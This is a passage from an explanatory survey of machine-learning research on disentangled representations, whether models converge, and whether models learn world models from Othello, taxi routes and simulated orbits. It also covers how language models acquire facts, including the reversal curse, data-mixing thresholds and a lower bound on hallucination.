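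Their theorem states that, given two or more statistically independent factors, infinitely many one-to-one functions turn them into new numbers that have the same distribution, although each new number depends on every original factor. Either set could have produced the same images with the same frequencies, so a learner that sees only the images has no evidence for one set over the other. A representation that is disentangled for one set is completely entangled for the other.

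Imagine photographs of cows that vary only in the animal's size, s, and the brightness of the light, b. Both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and neither depends on the other. Now define

p = (s + b)/√2 and q = (s − b)/√2.

Like s and b, p and q are independent and follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. Anyone who knows p and q can work out s and b. People find size and brightness natural and would find p and q bizarre, but the photographs provide no basis for preferring either pair.

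Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images, with 50 random seeds for each setting. The seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method. Some models disentangled the factors well, but they found no reliable way to identify these models without knowing the true factors. They also found no evidence that disentangled representations reduced the number of examples needed to learn later tasks.

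The theorem rules out any method that works on arbitrary data. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that real data may have structure that a learner can exploit if its assumptions fit the data.

Nelson and colleagues assume that the process that turns factors into data roughly preserves distances. When a white square moves one step to the right, the same number of pixels change wherever it started, so equal steps in position produce equal changes in the picture. A large square changes more pixels per step than a small one, but the distortion stays within limits if the sizes do. The assumption seems less likely to hold for text, where adding "not" barely changes the page but reverses the meaning.

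If the assumption holds and the factors are independent and do not follow bell curves, a network that perfectly reconstructs its input recovers the factors up to a rotation and a small error. Independent component analysis, an older statistical method, can then undo the rotation by finding axes along which the coordinates are as independent as possible. Suppose position and size are each spread evenly over the same range, so that they fill a square when plotted against each other. After a turn of 45 degrees they fill a diamond, and the coordinates are no longer independent, because a point in the far right corner can only be at middle height. The method turns the diamond back into a square, but it cannot identify which axis was position or which end of an axis is positive. It fails with bell curves because the cloud of points is round and looks the same after any turn. This is why it could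 not distinguish between the two descriptions of the cows.

On four sets of images with known factors, this recipe raised the average score for keeping one factor to each entry from 0.39 to 0.65. The best specialised method in the comparison scored 0.59. But on photographs of a real robot, the recipe raised the score only from 0.42 to 0.44, and a specialised method reached 0.51. Nelson and colleagues followed earlier practice and used the true factors to choose among training settings, so these are best-case results.

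Nelson and colleagues ran their practical test on cell images. Laboratories photograph huge numbers of cells to see what happens when they disable a gene, but the images also vary with the microscope, the laboratory and the day. These differences, called batch effects, can hide the biological ones. The researchers applied independent component analysis, without labels, to the representations of OpenPhenom, a large model trained on cell images with parts hidden. They then trained classifiers to tell gene-edited cells from normal ones, and tested the classifiers on plates of cells they had not been trained on.

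Each classifier's score is the probability that it ranks an edited sample above a normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the gene MTOR, the original representation scored 0.663. Whitening, a preparatory step that removes correlations between entries and equalises their spread, raised this to 0.690, and independent component analysis raised it to 0.705. A random rotation after whitening gave 0.679, so the choice of axes affected the score. Independent component analysis improved on whitening for all six genes, but the gains were small, between 0.004 and 0.025. The evidence that the new axes match real biological factors is indirect, since nobody has a list of those factors to compare them with.

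### Why it helps to know the source

Other ways around the impossibility theorem give the learner more than unlabelled data, such as labels. According to *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024), a model that performs optimally on many classification tasks must represent the underlying factors separately, as long as the tasks together cover all the factors. If no task depends on lighting, for example, the labels cannot help separate lighting from the other factors.

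Another is to intervene, which means changing one factor and leaving the others alone. For example, we could photograph the same cow before and after switching on a lamp. If b rises by 1 and s stays the same, then p rises by 0.71 and q falls by 0.71. A learner that knows that only one factor changed can reject p and q, because both changed.

Knowing where each example came from can do similar work, even if nobody measures or changes a factor. Suppose one farm keeps cows of very different sizes under steady light, so that s has variance 4 and b has variance 1. A second farm keeps cows of similar size under changeable skies, so the variances are 1 and 4. Size and brightness are independent on both farms, but p and q are not. Their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is

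(variance of s − variance of b)/2,

or +1.5 on the first farm and −1.5 on the second. A learner that looks for two coordinates that are uncorrelated on both farms will therefore reject p and q. As long as the alternatives are weighted sums like these, it can accept only size and brightness, apart from their order, sign and scale. Either farm alone would leave many other pairs that pass.

If we pool equal numbers of photographs from each farm and delete the farms' names, the covariances of +1.5 and −1.5 average to zero, so p and q look as uncorrelated as s and b. The pooled collection is more varied than either farm's, but it has lost the evidence that separated the factors. Some subtler traces remain. For instance, an extreme size seldom coincides with extreme light, but to use this, a learner would have to guess that the photographs came from two sources.

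A heterogeneous corpus is pooled data of this kind. Web pages carry hints about their origin, such as style and layout, and a language model may well pick up on them. But then training, rather than the developer, determines which sources the model distinguishes and how it uses the differences.

*Contextures*, a doctoral thesis (Zhai, 2025), gives a more general account of how extra information shapes a representation. In this account, a model learns from the association between an input and a second variable, the context. For a photograph, the context could be a category label, a caption, or a noisy copy of the picture. A model that learns the association fully keeps the properties of the input most strongly tied to the context. If the context is a caption, the model would keep what captions tend to mention.

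Zhai recommends mixing several contexts when each is too strongly or too weakly associated with the input. This is consistent with the example of the farms, because Zhai judges a representation by its usefulness for later tasks, which mixing may improve even as it makes the original factors harder to recover. The theory also suggests why separate models might agree. As models grow, they come closer to the best representation for their context, so large models with the same context should learn similar representations.

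### Do large models converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different designs, training objectives and types of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real objects. On this view, photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and a model that gets good enough at predicting either must come to represent that world. Huh and colleagues suggest that models converge because each additional task leaves fewer representations that can handle all of them, and because larger networks are more likely to find the best one.

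"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares two models by listing a photograph's nearest neighbours in each and counting how many appear on both lists. If three of ten neighbours match, the overlap is 0.3, and the paper averages this over many photographs. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks in a standard set had more overlap with each other. The paper also used captioned pictures from Wikipedia to compare each picture's neighbours in a vision model with its caption's neighbours in a language model. Language models that predicted text better had more overlap with vision models, although they had learned from text alone. Overlap with language models was higher for versions of CLIP, which learn from pictures and captions together, but it fell after these were fine-tuned to classify photographs.

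Later work supports part of this. *Representing Beauty* (2025) describes a method that translated between different models' representations without any matched examples to learn from. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) compared ten language models, some with very different designs. He measured how much each model's next-token predictions differed between pairs of texts, then checked whether the models ranked the pairs in the same order. The average rank correlation was 0.88, but only 0.62 when he used distances between internal representations halfway through the networks. The lower figure makes sense, because models can make the same predictions with different internal distances. A linear probe for eight categories of meaning was 72 per cent accurate within the same model and 66 per cent accurate when moved to another,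 compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. This is a single-author preprint, so the results need independent confirmation.

The main criticism concerns measurement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that common similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. One cause is width. Many scores compare the overall shape of two sets of points, and with long vectors and few examples, two random sets will seem to share some structure. The other cause is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models are much more likely to get a high score by chance.

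Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the examples. They pair the first model's representation of one picture with the second model's representation of a different picture, which destroys any real relationship, and compute the score again. They repeat this many times to learn how high the score can get by chance, and count only what exceeds that. If the original study reported the best match over all layers, they also take the best match in every shuffle.

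After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall shape disappeared. Models still agreed about which inputs were nearest neighbours, including between vision and language models, but not about how far apart those neighbours were. The paper proposes a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models come to agree about which inputs are close to each other. This is still a substantial finding, because equal predictions alone would not produce that agreement. In the example of the three texts, a stretch changed which texts were neighbours without changing the predictions. Something about how networks learn must therefore favour the agreement.

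*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have no consensus on what the models are converging towards, that different similarity measures give inconsistent results, and that the measured agreement also depends on which inputs are compared. Huh and colleagues themselves point out that different senses capture different information. Touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, so a model trained on touch and one trained on pictures might never fully agree.

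Models could converge completely and still have the wrong representation. Picozzi trained networks of three designs on pairs of artificial languages that used the same tokens equally often but followed different rules. When predictive accuracy was the same, the distances between predictions depended almost entirely on the language and hardly at all on the network's design. This kind of agreement shows that the networks learned the same statistics from their data, but those statistics may not describe the world accurately.

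The agreement between vision and language models is better evidence, because photographs and text reach the training data by different routes. But the routes are not fully independent, since people tend to photograph and write about the same things. Unusual subjects, such as a rabbit with four ears, are rare in both. In CounterCount, most of the models' wrong answers were the usual number for the subject. If several models with similar training data all answered "two" for a picture of a four-eared rabbit, their agreement would not be evidence that the answer was correct.

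## Does predicting data well teach a model the process that produced them?

Most data come from some process. A written list of moves in a board game, for example, comes from play on a board, with rules for how each move changes it. A model that predicts the next move may have learned an internal account of the board's states and those rules, which researchers call a world model. Or it may have learned rules of thumb that usually give the same answer but can fail when the task changes. Agreement between models can't show which of these a model has learned.

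Nobody can write down the process that produced the whole web, so researchers mostly study small artificial worlds where they know every state and rule.

### Reading a board from a list of moves

Early results were encouraging. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of Othello, each written as a list of random legal moves such as "C5, D6". In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The training data did not state that a board existed, or that C4 is next to C5.

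The model's preferred move was illegal in 93 per cent of positions before training and 0.01 per cent after. Memorising games could not explain this, because a model retrained without any game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, still chose an illegal move only 0.02 per cent of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the model's vectors whether each square was empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" is wrong about 47 per cent of the time. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time at every layer, but a two-layer probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26 per cent of the time on an untrained network, so the information came from training.

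To check that the model used this information, they altered its vectors until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. They then compared the model's most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board, and found an average of 2.68 errors with the original vectors but only 0.12 with the altered ones. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe was enough after all if it looked for a different concept. The model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a linear probe could read this with 99.6 per cent accuracy. For black and white, linear probes reached only about 75 per cent. Let m be +1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for the opponent's,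 and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black exactly when

m × t = 1,

and no weighted sum of m and t can reproduce that product. A researcher who looked only for "black" with a linear probe might have concluded that the model had no accurate picture of the board.

From about the middle of the game, the model often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, so the board did not explain everything the model did. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may use simpler rules once most squares are full, because nearly every empty square is then a legal move. Altering the model's internal board still changed its predictions in these late positions, so it seems to have used both the board and simpler rules.

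Charles Jin and Martin Rinard of MIT looked for something similar in a model trained on computer programs. For *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023), they generated 500,000 short programs that steer a robot around a grid with obstacles. They trained the model to predict each program from the grid before and after it ran. The training data left out the steps in between, but according to The Decoder, a technology news site, a linear probe could recover current and future states of the robot's world from the model's vectors. The probe improved as the model got better at writing correct programs.

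A probe could in principle learn to compute the robot's position from the program text, so Jin and Rinard added a control experiment to separate what the model represents from what the probe learns. The experiment was not designed to test whether the model uses these states when it writes a program, so it is weaker evidence than the altered Othello boards.

### Finding routes without a consistent map

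*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) takes the Othello results as evidence that language models can act as world models. It describes a world model as a mapping of a world that ideally preserves its structure: if a move turns one board into another, it also turns the first board's representation into the second's. A probe that reads one position at a time doesn't test whether the mapping preserves structure in this way.

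A high rate of legal moves doesn't show that a model has learned the rules of a game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A move is illegal only if its column is full, so a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states.

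Their main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They wrote each route as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, and trained models to predict the next direction. One model learned from the shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. A second learned from the shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, to imitate traffic. A third learned from routes that wandered at random.

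They then gave each model two scores. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the driver can continue in the same ways after either. The compression score measures how often the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction score covers continuations that are possible in only one of two different situations, and measures what share of them the model treats correctly. A perfect map would score 1 on both. In a separate test, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability, as if the driver had met a closed road.

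| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% |
| Shortest, altered distances | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% |
| Random | about 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

Without detours, the model trained on shortest routes gave the true shortest path 97 per cent of the time. A linear probe identified the current intersection from the model's vectors in 91 per cent of cases. A developer could not have predicted from either result that the model would handle detours very poorly.

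Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the third model's routes. It contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. To test whether a few errors could explain this, they added errors at the same rate to routes from the real map. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to Manhattan.

The random routes probably helped because they visit situations that an efficient driver avoids. The third model also had more data and more parameters than the first, but size alone does not explain the difference, since the second model was as large as the third and scored about as badly as the first. The pattern was the same in Othello, where the model trained on random games did well on both scores, while one trained on championship games did poorly and failed when the researchers forced unusual moves. There were far fewer championship games, so the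 amount of data may have contributed too. These results suggest that good examples of a task can teach a model less about the world behind it than random examples do.

### The inductive bias probe

The taxi experiment tested finished models on the task they had learned. Developers usually adapt a pretrained model to new tasks, so Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how a pretrained model learns a new task. If it learned the right world model in pretraining, its inductive bias should favour patterns that depend on the true state of that world. They call the test an inductive bias probe, but unlike an ordinary probe, it does not read the model's vectors.

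The researcher first proposes a world model, such as the Othello board, which assigns a state to every input. The researcher then creates many small datasets whose labels depend only on the state. For a yes-or-no label, the researcher can toss a coin for each state and give the result to every input in that state. The researcher fine-tunes a fresh copy of the pretrained model on each dataset and collects its predictions for other inputs.

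The predictions have no single correct answer, because a few examples may leave the labels of some states open. The test therefore compares predictions with each other. R-IB, the inductive bias towards respecting state, and D-IB, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, are

R-IB = probability that two inputs get the same prediction, if their states are the same

D-IB = 1 − probability that two inputs get the same prediction, if their states differ,

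averaged over the datasets.

Take a counter that starts at position 1 on a track of five positions and can move right, move left or stay. Call four sequences of moves A, B, C and D. A is "right" and B is "right, right, left", so both end at position 2. C is "right, right" and D is "right, stay, right", so both end at position 3. There are four ways to label the two positions with 0 or 1. Suppose a model ignores position and goes only by the last move, giving these predictions:

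| Label of position 2 | Label of position 3 | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The pairs in the same state are A–B and C–D. Over four datasets this makes eight comparisons, and the predictions agree in six, so R-IB = 6/8 = 0.75. The pairs in different states are A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D. Their predictions agree in 12 of 16 comparisons, so D-IB = 1 − 12/16 = 0.25.

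A model that based its predictions on position would predict 0011 in the second row and 1100 in the third. Its R-IB would be 1 and its D-IB 0.5. D-IB cannot be higher for this model because two different positions get the same label half the time. In their published results, Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that a perfect score is 1. A model that always answered 0 would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero, so the test needs both measures.

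Many worlds have continuous states, such as the positions of planets. For these, the researchers measure how similar two inputs' predictions are across the datasets:

similarity(x, x′) = −average of [prediction for x − prediction for x′]².

They compare this similarity with that of an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state directly. If the pretrained model extrapolates from the same state, the two sets of similarities should match.

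### Accurate orbits and a false law of gravity

The best-known use of the test concerns planets. In the seventeenth century, Kepler found that planets move around the sun in ellipses, which allowed accurate predictions. Newton later explained the ellipses with laws of force and motion. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says that the two accounts predicted the planets' motion about equally well, but that Newton's ideas could also be applied to new problems.

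Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. They trained a 109-million-weight transformer, the network design behind most language models, to predict the next position. It predicted very well. Its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller at a hundred steps.

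In Newtonian mechanics, a system's state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of this state. The model often made similar predictions for systems in very different states, and different predictions for systems in nearly the same state.

They then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on a planet. Newton's law gives the strength of this force as

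F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. For our own solar system, the model received the correct force at 1 per cent of the points, but its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They applied it to the model's predictions for five separate samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which includes neither the distance nor the second mass. When they applied the same procedure to an oracle with access to the true state, it recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

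Symbolic regression will find some formula for any set of numbers, including poor predictions, so these strange formulas don't show that the model has stored them as laws. The evidence is that the predictions follow neither Newton's law nor any other single law.

The force on a planet can't be worked out from its path alone, because a planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass. But Vafa and colleagues also gave the model two correct force values from each test system. The masses do not change within a system, so the model only had to account for the distance. The researchers repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of more similar mass, and the model still didn't recover the law.

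A better objection is that nothing in pretraining favored Newton's laws over Kepler's, which is another case of underspecification. The simulation left out the forces between planets, so each orbit was an exact ellipse, and a model could predict every position by learning to continue ellipses.

### What the models favoured instead

Vafa and colleagues ran the test on Othello and on the track from the example above, using five network designs. On a track with only two positions, the models had a strong bias towards the true position, but this bias weakened as the researchers added positions. With five positions, all five designs made only legal moves, yet the transformer scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB. An older design, which processes a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

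The models seemed to rely more on the set of legal next moves than on the full state. On a track of five positions, moving left and right are both legal at positions 2, 3 and 4, so a model that only predicts legal moves has little need to distinguish them. In Othello, the transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves, so it was more likely to treat boards alike if they allowed the same moves. When models were fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, many of the wrong boards still had exactly the right legal moves.

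This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that a linear probe can read almost the whole Othello board from the model's internal vectors. Vafa and colleagues point out that many summaries of the state may be readable from the same vectors, and that an ordinary probe cannot show which the model will rely on when it learns something new.

Their own results also show that pretraining taught the model something useful about the board. They trained transformers on three new tasks, each of which depends only on the position of the discs:

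| | R-IB | D-IB | Which colour has more discs | Whether black has more discs in the top half | Whether black has more discs on the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not pretrained | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75% | 86% | 97% |
| Pretrained on Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 | 96% | 97% | 99.6% |

On the inductive bias probe, pretraining did not strengthen the transformer's bias toward the board state, and it made the model worse at distinguishing boards. But the pretrained model was much better at the first two tasks. The probe and the tasks therefore measure different things. A model may be able to use information about the board when a task supplies enough evidence, even if it does not treat the board as the natural basis for new patterns. Poor scores on the probe do not show that a model lacks all knowledge of the state.

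### Changing the training to get Newton's law

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the orbital failure to how Vafa and colleagues presented the data. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens. Neighbouring tokens started with unrelated random vectors, so the model had to learn from the data which positions were close together. It learned this only partly. The best linear estimate of the true coordinates from its token vectors explained about 86 per cent of their variation, and a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate positions, a model can't compute distances or a force that depends on them.

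Liu and colleagues trained new models on coordinates written as ordinary numbers instead of tokens. At first, small errors accumulated until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to past positions during training made the models less sensitive to such errors, and they then predicted better than the models that used tokens.

The new models still did not learn Newton's law when given 100 past positions. Linear probes on their vectors explained 99.8 per cent of the variation in the size and shape of the ellipse, but only about 90 per cent of the variation in the force. When the researchers limited the model to the last two positions, the probes explained 99.9 per cent for the force and about 90 per cent for the ellipse.

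The limit works because of how Newton's laws determine motion. For short time steps Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed. The remaining term is the bend in its path, which comes from its acceleration, or force divided by mass. A model given only two positions cannot fit an ellipse reliably, so it has to compute something equivalent to the force to predict the bend. With 100 positions, it can fit the ellipse and continue the curve.

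The models with longer memories also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose the model with the lowest error would therefore have chosen one that learned Kepler's ellipses over one that learned Newton's law. To get Newton's law, Liu and colleagues had to accept worse predictions and limit the model's memory in a way they knew suited that law. Such a limit does give developers control over what a model learns, but only if they already know a good deal about the process.

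Their experiment was also easier than the original. All the planets orbited a sun of the same mass, and the time between recorded positions was always the same. Vafa and colleagues had fine-tuned their models on new tasks, but these researchers instead used linear probes to look for the force. They expect a model that computes forces to do better in unfamiliar situations, but call this speculation.

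### Tests on large general models

Most of these models are small, and each was trained on a single kind of sequence. A general language model is trained on physics textbooks, road directions and game manuals as well as raw examples, so it could connect the explanations with the examples in ways that a model trained only on planetary positions cannot. There is less evidence about general models, and the older tests used systems that developers have since replaced.

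In 2024, Vafa and his colleagues on the taxi study gave GPT-4 puzzles about seating three people in three seats. It answered correctly every time when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often accepted different further statements after each. Its score on compression, which measures this kind of consistency, was only 0.21. Similarly, the taxi models could find a route but did not treat two ways of reaching an intersection as leading to the same place.

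The orbital study included a small test of three commercial models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Their owners do not release the weights, and fine-tuning a large model many times would be expensive, so the researchers put the examples in the prompt. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the rest. Most of the answers were poor. The prompt mentioned a planet orbiting the sun but did not identify the numbers as forces, so the models had to work that out. All three might well have stated Newton's law if asked, and the test gives little indication of how well they would predict the forces if told that the law was relevant.

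More recent evidence, however, suggests that language models learn something about what can happen in the world as well as which words go together. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) describes a study in which models distinguished internally between commonplace, improbable, impossible and nonsensical events. But people write differently about unlikely and impossible events, so a model might separate the two without having learned the rules that make an event impossible.

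## Can anyone predict which facts a model will acquire?

A corpus often states facts in plain words, so a model doesn't have to work them out from examples, as it does the rules of a game or the laws of motion. Models still give wrong answers about many facts that their corpora contain. Whether a model can use a fact depends on how often the fact appears, how varied its wording is, the order in which its parts are stated, and what else the model has to store.

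### How often the corpus states a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) matched quiz questions with the documents that could have taught a model the answers. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the pretraining documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered about 25 per cent of questions with around ten such documents, and more than 55 per cent of those with around 10,000.

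People who could see the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which makes it less likely that models do badly on rare facts because those facts are harder. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time without the documents that matched a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped significantly on questions that originally had many matching documents, but changed little on questions with few, because the original model already did badly on them. The document counts are approximate, since only a third of the matched documents in a sample of 300 contained enough information to answer the question.

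Pooling more sources may not help a model learn rare facts much. Kandpal and colleagues compared five text collections and found that mostly the same facts were common or rare in each, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

These models are now old, but models from 2025 still got rare facts wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama 4 also gave wrong titles for his doctoral dissertation. These errors about one person illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is.

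### Stored but out of reach

A model can memorise a text word for word and still be unable to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work in six sentences. They pretrained a small model on all the biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions about half the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They tested it on questions about the other half.

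| Biographies in pretraining | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One per person, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five per person, different wording, fixed order | 41% |
| Five per person, same wording, shuffled order | 70% |
| Five per person, different wording, shuffled order | 96.6% |

The model in the first row predicted the biographies almost perfectly. A larger model trained on them 1,350 times still could not answer the questions.

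To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to try to read a person's employer from the model's vectors at different points in the biography. With one biography per person, the probe was right about 2 per cent of the time until just before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to almost 100 per cent. With five varied and shuffled biographies, it was almost always right as soon as the person's name had appeared.

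The fixed order allowed the model to predict "Meta Platforms" from everything before it, including the person's birth date, hometown, field of study and university. That reduces the training error just as well as linking the employer to the person's name, so this is another case of underspecification. But a question supplies only the name, so the model lacks the other details it relied on. Shuffling the sentences makes the name the only clue that is always available.

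When Allen-Zhu and Li included several varied biographies for each person in a group of "celebrities" but only one for everyone else, accuracy improved for the others too. Adding questions to pretraining also helped. When pretraining included questions about half of the people from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6 per cent of questions about the rest, even with only one biography per person.

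*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) keeps this design. It adapts the same biographies and describes sufficient variation in the text as crucial for acquiring knowledge rather than memorising the wording.

### The reversal curse

Varied wording does not help a model recall a fact in reverse if every version puts the two halves in the same order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. The largest model was right 96.7 per cent of the time when a question gave the description and asked for the name, as in the training text, but 0.1 per cent of the time when a question gave the name and asked for the description.

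The researchers found no sign that the models had learned even a weak reverse link. When they took facts that the training text had stated with the name first and gave the model the description, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the dataset. Yet models easily reversed a fact that was in the prompt, so they could make the inference in general. The reverse link is probably missing because each correction during training makes a word more probable given the words before it, and nothing in the procedure also makes the earlier words more probable given the later ones.

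Berglund and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given the parents it had named, it could name the celebrity child only 33 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning might have lowered the second figure by teaching GPT-4 to withhold personal information, but Llama models without such fine-tuning were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

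The extent of the curse depends on the training method. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80 per cent on a reversed task where Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. The example above would become "Uriah Hawthorne is 'Abyssal Melodies' of composer the". This greatly improved performance on reversed questions. They argue that the problem persists in ordinary training even with trillions of tokens, because many facts are rare and may never appear in both orders.

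These tests used models from 2024 or earlier. Larger corpora and rewritten text may have since made the failure less common, but a developer who needs a model to recall a fact in both directions still has good reason to state it both ways in the training data.

### Thresholds in the training mixture

A model's recall of facts can improve suddenly rather than gradually as those facts become more frequent in its training data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of invented people with ordinary web text and varied the share of biographies. With biographies of 1.28 million people and a model with 410 million weights, accuracy rose from near zero when biographies made up 30 per cent of the training text to 80 per cent when they made up 40 per cent. They found similar jumps in models with up to 6.9 billion weights,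 and in a simple skill, calculating the slope between two points.

Longer training barely helped below the threshold. At a share of 20 per cent, a model with 70 million weights still had near-zero accuracy after training on each of 320,000 biographies about 3,000 times.

Their explanation is that a model has limited room and fills it with whatever lowers its total error most. Storing part of a biographical fact helps only when that fact comes up. Let r be the share of biographies in the corpus and p the frequency of one fact within the biographies. The fact is worth storing only if

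r × p > (1 − r) × A × α × M^−(α+1).

M is the model's capacity. The right-hand side is the improvement on web text from one more unit of capacity, with A and α describing how quickly that improvement shrinks as models grow. If biographies are a small part of the corpus, the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is therefore roughly proportional to

1 / M^(α+1).

Gu and colleagues measured α on web text and predicted an exponent of 1.28, which is fairly close to the 1.15 they found in their experiment. At the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

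The theory implies that a model may learn more facts from fewer biographies, because removing some makes the rest more frequent if biographies keep the same share of the corpus. Gu and colleagues removed half of the biographies from a mixture from which a model had learned almost nothing, and accuracy rose to 37 per cent. When they kept 62.5 per cent of the biographies, accuracy was near zero. Adding short summaries of the key facts in Wikipedia biographies also worked, and in one case increased the number of facts learned twentyfold.

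Gu and colleagues tested three families of public models, Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2, on facts from Wikipedia, using an article's page views as a rough measure of how common its facts are on the web. As predicted, larger models generally reached 60 per cent accuracy on less popular facts, although the rate of improvement differed between families. So the effect of frequency extends to models from 2024. A sharp jump is less likely in a real corpus because, as the researchers point out, real sources mix easy and difficult material, and each kind may have its own threshold.

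Thresholds are a problem for forecasting because developers often test a mixture on a small model before training a large one. If the small model falls below the threshold, it will learn almost nothing from a source that the large model could learn well.

### A minimum error rate from facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues predict a minimum error rate for a class of facts without examining how the model works. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, they expect a base model (one that has only been pretrained) to get at least 20 per cent of birthday facts wrong.

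The argument concerns facts a model has never seen, rather than facts it saw once and forgot. Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else. Then about one in five further statements from the same source should concern someone whose birthday is not in the corpus. Alan Turing devised this way of estimating how much remains unseen. The model has no information about these people's birthdays, so a guess is right only once in 365 attempts.

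In full, the bound is

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of statements that appear once, W is the number of wrong answers to each question, N is the number of statements, and δ measures how badly the model is calibrated. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies. With s = 0.2, W = 364, N = 100 million and perfect calibration, the right-hand side is

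0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 = 0.18.

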